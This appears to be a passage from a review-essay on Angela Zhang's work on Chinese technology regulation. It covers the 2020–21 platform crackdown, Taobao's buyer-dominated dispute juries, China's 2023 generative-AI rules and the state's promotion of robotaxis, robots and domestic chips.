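Zhang applies the model to antitrust, data protection and labour in turn. In antitrust, the years of leniency left Alibaba and Tencent leading two rival camps. Users of Tencent's messaging app WeChat could not open links to Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, and Taobao did not accept Tencent's payment service. After the signal changed, SAMR acted against other companies besides Alibaba. It fined the food-delivery company Meituan, blocked a merger between two video-game streaming sites, Huya and Douyu, and made Tencent's music business give up exclusive deals with record labels. It also sent Alibaba sixteen requests that covered consumer protection and data as well as competition. Zhang interprets this as SAMR using a popular campaign to extend its reach. SAMR's antitrust bureau rose in rank in November 2021, with plans to grow from about 40 officials to 150 in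 five years.

The main agency for data was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the government set up in 2014 to coordinate internet regulation. It polices online content as well as data security. The CAC had reportedly advised the ride-hailing company Didi to postpone its New York listing. Didi went ahead, and two days later, on 2 July 2021, the CAC announced a cybersecurity investigation. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. By the end of the year Didi had said it would leave the New York exchange. The CAC also drafted rules requiring companies that held large amounts of data to pass a security review before listing abroad, which gave it a say it had previously lacked over share offerings.

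Labour is the clearest example of why officials waited to act. Platforms lobbied for support by arguing that they created jobs, while many couriers and drivers worked without social insurance or compensation for injuries. Some went on strike, and one driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages. Tight delivery deadlines also caused frequent traffic accidents, which harmed the public as well. During the crackdown, the government pressed platforms to treat workers better and charge small merchants less.

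The campaign changed the market itself much less. Zhang told The Wire China that Alibaba and Didi had lost a little market share but few new competitors had appeared. The stricter data rules also burden small companies more, because they have less money for compliance. In an interview republished by The Strategist, she said the largest companies had become so powerful that changing the competitive landscape would now be extremely difficult.

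Zhang collected more than 1,000 Chinese court judgments involving platforms, but Yan complains that the book gives the findings very little space. This is a loss because Zhang argues that Chinese courts have tended to help the platforms, and the judgments could show how often. Yan also objects that Zhang uses the word "regulation" for practices that have little in common with its Western meaning. Yan, who did research in China more than a decade ago, recalls that police could take control of an online company's office by unplugging its broadband.

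### Juries of shoppers

Platforms also make and enforce their own rules, and Zhang devotes two chapters of *High Wire* to this self-regulation. The most detailed evidence comes from *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, her prize-winning study with Alan Kwan and S. Alex Yang, published in Management Science in 2024.

In 2012 Alibaba launched the Taobao Public Jury, in which users vote on disputes. If a buyer says that a coat does not match its description and the seller refuses a refund, the buyer can take the case to Taobao's customer service or to the jury. Jurors are volunteers who have been registered for more than a year and have a good credit history on the platform, and the majority decides.

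The study covers transaction disputes from June 2016 to February 2018. In that time more than 155,500 jurors cast over 6.2 million votes on more than 630,000 cases. The juries decided the median case in 73 minutes, whereas customer service could take three or four business days. But about 80% of the jurors were buyers, and sellers complained that buyers sided with each other.

To test this, Kwan and colleagues compared how buyers and sellers voted on the same case. In simplified form, the comparison is:

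$$V_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta S_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$V_{ij}$ is 1 if juror $j$ votes for the seller in case $i$, and $S_j$ is 1 if the juror is a seller. $\alpha_i$ accounts for everything particular to the case, such as how good the seller's evidence is. The coefficient $\beta$ is the gap in voting between seller and buyer jurors. Taobao allocated cases almost at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from sellers choosing cases that suited them.

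Seller jurors were about 10% more likely than buyer jurors to vote for the seller. The gap was as large as 23 percentage points among jurors with no experience, but about one point, or 95% smaller, at the median level of experience. It was wider in close cases and when jurors had seen their own side lose more often than they thought right. However, the study's simulations suggest that biased votes changed the majority in no more than 2% of cases.

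Enlarging juries by raising the number of votes needed to win from seven to 16 would reduce the affected cases by only 4–17% and could double the time to a decision, because it would bring in more inexperienced jurors. Sending close cases to experienced jurors and clear ones to inexperienced jurors would reduce the effect of bias by at least 40%.

Zhang concludes from such schemes that fear of state intervention led Chinese platforms to share power with their users, and that authoritarian regulation can therefore encourage more democratic forms of self-government. Yeo disagrees, and thinks the companies were protecting their own operations more than serving consumers.

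The history of these juries favours Yeo's view. eBay tried one in India in 2008 and an affiliate launched another in the Netherlands in 2011, so quick, cheap decisions by volunteers can appeal to a platform even where the government is not authoritarian. Taobao also kept the final decision, since a dissatisfied party could ask its employees to re-examine the case, according to Sixth Tone. Zhang can point out that Taobao users voted on some of the marketplace's rules as well as on disputes, which goes beyond customer service. But the study measures whether jurors were fair, so it cannot show why Alibaba let them vote or how much power the company gave up.

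### Concern, control or agility

According to *High Wire*, Guarini Global's announcement of a talk by Zhang, many Western experts saw the crackdown as an assault on private business, a view she calls overly simplistic. She told The Wire China that the government had "very strong, legitimate reasons" to act in each case. She criticizes the method, which she thinks caused severe losses despite the government's reasonable aims.

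The consequences nevertheless look much like what the critics feared. According to the publisher's description in HKU Law's *New book by Angela Zhang* (2024), the crackdown led the private sector to retreat and the state to advance. State bodies also bought more "golden shares", small stakes that come with a board seat and a veto over some decisions. Zhang says the state has so far used these only in social media companies, mainly to control content, and warns against overstating their power. Ant is a harder case for her, because it had to sell half of its lending business to state companies, according to a contributor to a DigiChina forum (2023). The sale brought in capital, which a cautious bank regulator would want, but it also reduced Ant's control. Concern about risk and a wish for control can lead to the same decision, so the outcome alone doesn't show what the leaders wanted.

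Another contributor to the forum, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, shares Zhang's view that the government had real policy aims but rejects the idea that policy swings like a pendulum. He prefers the word "rectification" to "crackdown" because the new approach to large platforms is permanent. The campaign was also less sudden than it looked. Work on two major data laws began in 2018, and in 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an agenda that contained many of the later measures. Zhang can reply that the government was still promising a tolerant approach in May 2020. But Creemers's evidence suggests that officials had prepared much of the policy in advance, and that its speed and force were the main surprise.

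Lizhi Liu offers a different explanation for the years of lenient regulation. In China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*, the interviewer summarises it as "strategic nonregulation" and "institutional outsourcing", meaning that the state let platforms grow and take on some tasks of government. Taobao's juries, which do some of the work of small-claims courts, fit this explanation well. If Liu is right, leniency was partly an informed choice by leaders, not only a result of timid officials and missing information.

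Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, gives the most favourable account of Chinese flexibility. Xue helped to develop the idea of "agile governance", which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes as the dominant framework in Chinese academic work on AI governance. In an interview with Kuo, in *Agile Governance*, Xue explained that regulators of fast-moving technology should accept incomplete rules, act quickly with light tools, and stop treating companies as opponents. Zhang used "agility" to mean something much rougher, the power of a few leaders to mobilise the whole bureaucracy at once. The Alibaba case fits her meaning better, because an agile regulator in Xue's sense would have taken up JD.com's complaint in 2015 with a modest remedy, instead of waiting five years and then startling the market.

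### Does the model predict?

Zhang applies the model beyond the tech crackdown, to the property market, private tutoring, the one-child policy and the sudden end of China's Covid restrictions. The one-child policy lasted more than three decades and the tech crackdown eighteen months, so a model that fits both is little help in predicting when policy will next shift. Yeo likewise says researchers still need to identify what conditions trigger a shift in the regulation of generative AI.

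The model does yield some forecasts, however. In 2024 Zhang expected regulators to be wary of new action against technology companies, and later to tighten again. They did so fairly soon: *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* (Guan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a new wave of scrutiny after a cabinet meeting in November 2024. In the summer of 2025 JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba fought an expensive price war over fast delivery, and regulators stepped in again as a result (Caixin Global, *China's Tech Price Wars Demand a Smarter Referee*, 2025). That October the authorities began a campaign against destructive competition between platforms. They used hotels and restaurants as a testing ground and issued a list of 49 prohibited practices (Caixin Global, *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition*, 2026).

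Zhang was right that leniency would not last. The new intervention fits her model less well in form, because published rules and a trial in two industries are milder than a one-sentence notice that costs a company $100 billion. They look closer to the "normalized" supervision that several contributors to DigiChina expected in early 2023. Perhaps officials learned from the last crackdown, but in her model the only lesson they can learn is to be afraid of acting. A long run of steady, moderate enforcement would count against her pendulum model, and there has been some evidence of this since late 2024.

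Zhang's later work also complicates the model. In 2026 she and Yang discussed their idea of the "platform state" in *The Platform State* on the Sinica Podcast. They argued that Beijing eases its shortage of information by building an ecosystem of competing private companies, and they treated overshooting as a strategy for steering industries. In *High Wire*, by contrast, overshooting is mostly an accident caused by slow information and frightened officials. Both accounts can be true of different industries, but if so, a sudden swing in policy doesn't by itself show that the leaders were badly informed.

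## Writing on AI regulation since 2023

China began to regulate AI while the tech crackdown was still under way. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and rules on deepfakes in January 2023. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request). The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect that August. Before launching a service that could sway public opinion, a company had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC, a licensing requirement that no other country imposed on such services.

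In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 draft that the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law later published, Zhang argues that the rules are strict about censorship and lenient about almost everything else. She disagrees with the many Western experts who thought that rules like these would hold Chinese companies back. In her view, they serve mainly to signal to investors and officials that Beijing wants the industry to grow, and to get ministries, companies and local governments to work together on it. The government has good reasons to be lenient, since it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. In 2023 it also faced an economic slump and American limits on chip exports.

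### Law as a signal

Legal scholars usually say people obey the law because they fear punishment or accept the authority behind it. Richard McAdams adds a third reason, which he calls the expressive power of law. People can learn from a law what others expect of them, and it can give them a common point to coordinate around. Most drivers would keep to the right side of the road without any police, because they know everyone else will.

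Zhang thinks this power is especially strong in China, where officials and judges look for any hint of what the leaders above them want. What a law omits can also be a hint. For two decades, Chinese internet companies got around limits on foreign ownership by using offshore holding companies that collect a Chinese firm's profits by contract. A 2015 draft of the Foreign Investment Law would have restricted the practice. The final law of 2019 left out the restriction, and many investors took this to mean that the practice was allowed.

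A law is also a more credible signal than a speech because several ministries usually have to agree on it first. This is why Zhang pays close attention to the changes between the draft and final rules on generative AI.

| Issue | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | CAC alone | CAC and six other agencies |
| Research and business-only services | No clear exemption | Exempt if not open to the public in China |
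| Accuracy of output and training data | Provider must ensure it | Provider must take appropriate measures |
| Model produces illegal content | Provider must fine-tune it within three months | No deadline |
| User breaks the rules | Provider must suspend or end the service | Provider may warn the user or limit some functions |
| What counts as a user violation | Illegal acts and breaches of commercial or social ethics | Illegal acts only |
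| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |

The CAC's main job is to control online content. Three of the six agencies that joined it, the NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), promote the AI industry. Zhang infers that the supporters of growth had prevailed over those who wanted strict control. However, the censors kept the requirements that mattered most to them, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values".

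The comparison is the article's best evidence, since the government gave way to companies on nearly every point within three months. It is weaker evidence that anyone received a signal. Zhang measured investors' daily reactions in her work on public shaming, but she offers no similar test here. Regulators elsewhere also soften their drafts after companies complain, so lobbying alone could explain the changes.

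Her evidence on coordination has a similar gap, because the measures may have encouraged the activity she describes but did not start it. The measures call for shared training data, better use of computing power and a Chinese role in global standards, and Zhang lists many projects of this kind. Chinese developers are short of good text because only 1.5% of websites are in Chinese, compared with about 56% in English. By late August 2023, Beijing had released 59 training datasets from 26 organisations. At least 17 city governments later promised vouchers to help start-ups pay for computing. But Beijing had announced its data policy in May, two months before the final measures, and Shenzhen and Shanghai had passed their own AI laws in 2022.

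Zhang concedes part of this, citing research that found much of China's progress in AI came from competition between companies and between local governments, with rather little national coordination. She also admits that interim rules are a weak commitment, because the government can easily replace them.

### A short-term advantage and a late response

The licensing rule was less of an obstacle than it looked. On 31 August 2023, two weeks after the measures took effect, 11 companies received approval. By January 2024 the CAC had approved more than 40 models and related applications. Lawyers told Zhang that many companies now only had to register their security assessment with a local CAC office. She also found no case of the authorities using the new AI laws to hold a Chinese company liable for AI-related infringements.

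She compares this with the European Union, whose AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, and with the United States, where AI companies face private lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation. She concludes that Chinese companies may have a short-term advantage, which will shrink as they expand abroad and have to follow foreign rules.

That conclusion is plausible, but the approval rule may have been a real burden. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, counted 238 large language models in China in January 2024, of which only about 40 had approval. Zhang treats the rest as a sign of how much AI escapes oversight, but some of them may have been waiting for a licence. The American side of the comparison has also changed, because the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's AI orders.

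In the other half of the article, Zhang warns that Chinese leaders may discover AI dangers too late, as she thinks they did with Covid and the property market. She doesn't think they are indifferent to AI accidents, and she expects them to act forcefully once a danger is obvious. The measures leave out AI that companies use internally or sell to other businesses, and even for services offered to the public, the security assessment mostly covers content. Ethics reviews depend largely on universities and companies policing themselves, and some leading models had not gone through rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities.

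Zhang therefore wants more international dialogue, above all between China and the United States, to make up for weak institutions at home. She also wants Washington to reconsider its controls on chip exports. She argues that they push China towards self-sufficiency and leave Americans knowing less about Chinese AI. The argument for talks is the stronger of the two. By Zhang's account, the two governments were showing signs of cooperation on AI safety in January 2024, three months after Washington had tightened the chip controls, so talks do not have to wait for a change in the controls.

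Lenience on copyright could hurt the AI industry it is meant to help. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion could have copyright, because the user's choice of prompts and settings was original. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, built a two-period economic model in which a regulator chooses how much AI companies must pay for the work they train on and how much protection AI-generated work receives. In the model, the most skilled creators work by themselves, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled produce nothing. Free use of existing training data benefits everyone when there is plenty of it. When data is scarce, better models depend on new human work, which free use discourages. Strong copyright for AI output makes the shortage worse by drawing creators towards AI tools. Yang and Zhang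 therefore propose that regulators set the two rules together and revise them as conditions change. They also propose that regulators who protect AI output strongly when data is scarce make AI companies pay human creators. The result depends on the model's assumption that human work is more useful for training than AI output.

### Will AI companies face a crackdown?

In *High Wire*, Zhang argues that lenient regulation lets problems build up until a crisis leads to a crackdown. Reviewing the book, Yeo asks whether generative AI will follow this pattern and disputes two of Zhang's claims about how China will regulate it.

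Zhang writes that the CAC lacks the capacity and resources of older ministries such as the MIIT and the NDRC. Yeo finds this paradoxical because the book elsewhere describes the CAC as a politically powerful super-regulator with close ties to the Party. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the CAC needed only authority to order Didi's removal from the app stores, but it needs engineers to judge whether a model is safe. The history of the 2023 measures also suggests that the CAC's power has limits, because it had to share the final text with six other agencies and lost many of its proposals. Still, Yeo has a point about censorship, where the CAC has long experience and plenty of power.

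Zhang also expects China to follow American caution about regulating AI, because Beijing will not want to handicap its own companies. Yeo doubts this, citing Xi Jinping's 2014 statement that there is "no national security without cybersecurity", the CAC's control of content and the state's golden shares. Most of this evidence concerns political control, which Zhang agrees is strict whatever Washington does. Her claim makes more sense for the regulation of harms such as fraud or faulty products.

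Events in 2026 give Yeo more support on this point. On 10 April, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI services that imitate human companions. According to a University of Cologne blog post, these are the world's first national rules specifically for such services, and they treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. China adopted them after the United States had moved towards fewer federal rules, so American restraint did not stop Beijing from regulating a new harm first.

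The same rules are some evidence against Zhang's claim in *The Promise and Perils* that recent Chinese AI laws give the public little protection. They also don't look like the start of a crackdown, because they cover only services that offer sustained emotional interaction.

In The Innovator's *Angela Zhang On How China Emulates Platform Companies*, Zhang describes another kind of restriction, in which Beijing guards a mature industry by keeping its data, talent, technology and capital from leaking to rivals. The government reportedly withholds the passports of top AI researchers, and Zhang cites a Financial Times article on how it discourages scientists in some fields from publishing in leading international journals. These controls limit what people and companies can do abroad, but their purpose is to keep valuable technology in China, so they are weak evidence of whether regulators have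 lost patience with the industry at home.

So the lenient phase has lasted, with some targeted exceptions but no general crackdown on AI companies. This doesn't refute the model, because regulators left the platforms mostly alone for about five years before they acted in late 2020, and less than three and a half years have passed since the final measures on generative AI. But the steadier regulation of platforms since late 2024 does count against the model, and more rules like those of April 2026 would too.

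### Two columns and a forum

Zhang's recent writing for a general audience compares the American and Chinese systems more directly. In November 2025, Zhang (2025) defended the American mixture of federal and state rules in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*. She argued that courts can review what regulators do, states can try different approaches, and a mistake in one place need not spread to the rest. She considered China's system friendlier to business but more volatile. She also answered critics who complain that companies must comply with a patchwork of American rules. In the version that the Dhaka Courier reprinted, she wrote that such patchworks tend to converge and offer the flexibility that fast-changing technology needs.

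Four months later, Zhang and Yang (2026) were more impressed by China. They had argued that the Chinese state acts like a platform company, setting the terms on which private firms compete, and in their column *The Rise of the Chinese Platform State* they applied this idea to AI. The column focused on physical AI, meaning robots, drones and self-driving cars. These machines need real-world data, which they collect in use, so early deployment leads to better machines and then to wider deployment.

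Law plays a more practical role here than in Zhang's 2024 article. In 2022 Baidu received the first Chinese permits for fully driverless commercial taxis, and Yang and Zhang write that within three years Chinese robotaxi companies were operating in more than 20 cities in China. The authorities also brought together more than 120 companies, universities and industry groups to agree on common standards for humanoid robots, which lowers costs and makes data easier to share. New limits on sending car data abroad keep that data for Chinese firms and have helped delay Tesla's driver-assistance system in China.

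In June 2026, Zhang and Yang discussed the same themes on an episode of the Sinica Podcast recorded at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Dalian. The host's notes describe law as the "sixth layer" of China's AI stack, alongside layers such as chips and models. They also contrast the light regulation of generative AI with physical AI, "a different species entirely". A company needs the state's permission to run driverless cars on public roads, whereas a chatbot company mostly wants the state not to interfere. The advantage Zhang sees in Chinese law has therefore shifted from light regulation to active help from the state.

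Zhang told The Innovator that Beijing wants to repeat with chips what it did with batteries. China tied subsidies for electric cars to the use of domestic batteries, and within about five years Chinese batteries were cheaper than Japanese and Korean ones. Now it tightly controls purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip despite huge demand, so that Chinese chipmakers can sell more and learn faster. A state fund also took a stake of less than 0.3% in the AI company DeepSeek, and was the only investor in the round with a vote. Zhang thinks this stake is also meant to help Chinese chipmakers, by nudging DeepSeek towards their chips, but she admits that very little about the arrangement is public.

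The battery comparison is useful but may be too hopeful. A slightly worse battery still powers a car, while an AI company that trains on slower chips risks falling behind its rivals straight away. Zhang's own 2024 article reported limited progress on Chinese chips. By 2026 she could point to Meituan, which had recently trained a model entirely on domestic chips, though the cost of doing so was still unclear.

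### Decentralisation at home and abroad

Zhang's praise of American decentralisation in November is compatible, up to a point, with her praise of Chinese coordination in March, because the two concern different tasks. Courts and state governments are good at correcting bad rules, and a coordinated bureaucracy is good at getting robots onto the streets. Yang and Zhang say that China's model is not inherently superior and that the United States is often better at producing breakthroughs. Zhang also told The Innovator that America and Europe could not simply copy the Chinese model. In Davos, she had discussed this with someone who ran an industrial park in Vietnam, where the government can also act quickly but the domestic market is too small for many experiments at once.

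China is also less centralised than the contrast suggests. Zhang told The Innovator that competing local governments run many experiments in parallel, which she counts among China's strengths. In November, local experimentation had been an argument for American federalism. She can answer that an American state makes its own laws and can defend them in court, while a Chinese city can experiment only as long as Beijing allows it. That difference is real, but it makes the case for the American system depend more on the courts than on local experimentation.

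Zhang's views on resistance are harder to reconcile. In Dalian, she listed low institutional resistance as one of the three parts of China's "state capacity", alongside a coordinated bureaucracy and control of resources such as land and finance. Her American counterexamples were cities that suspend data-centre projects and newspapers that report on a driverless taxi hitting a cat. In her November column, however, the same local powers and outside checks make American regulation resilient. In *High Wire*, she also gives censorship as one reason Chinese leaders learn about problems so late.

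If that is right, a late response would be most dangerous in physical AI, since a faulty robotaxi can kill someone. When the press stays quiet about robotaxis, they spread more easily, but early signs of faults are also hidden. Yet when Yang and Zhang list the serious risks of China's approach, they name bad investments, overcapacity and inefficiency, but not the accidents Zhang had warned about two years earlier.
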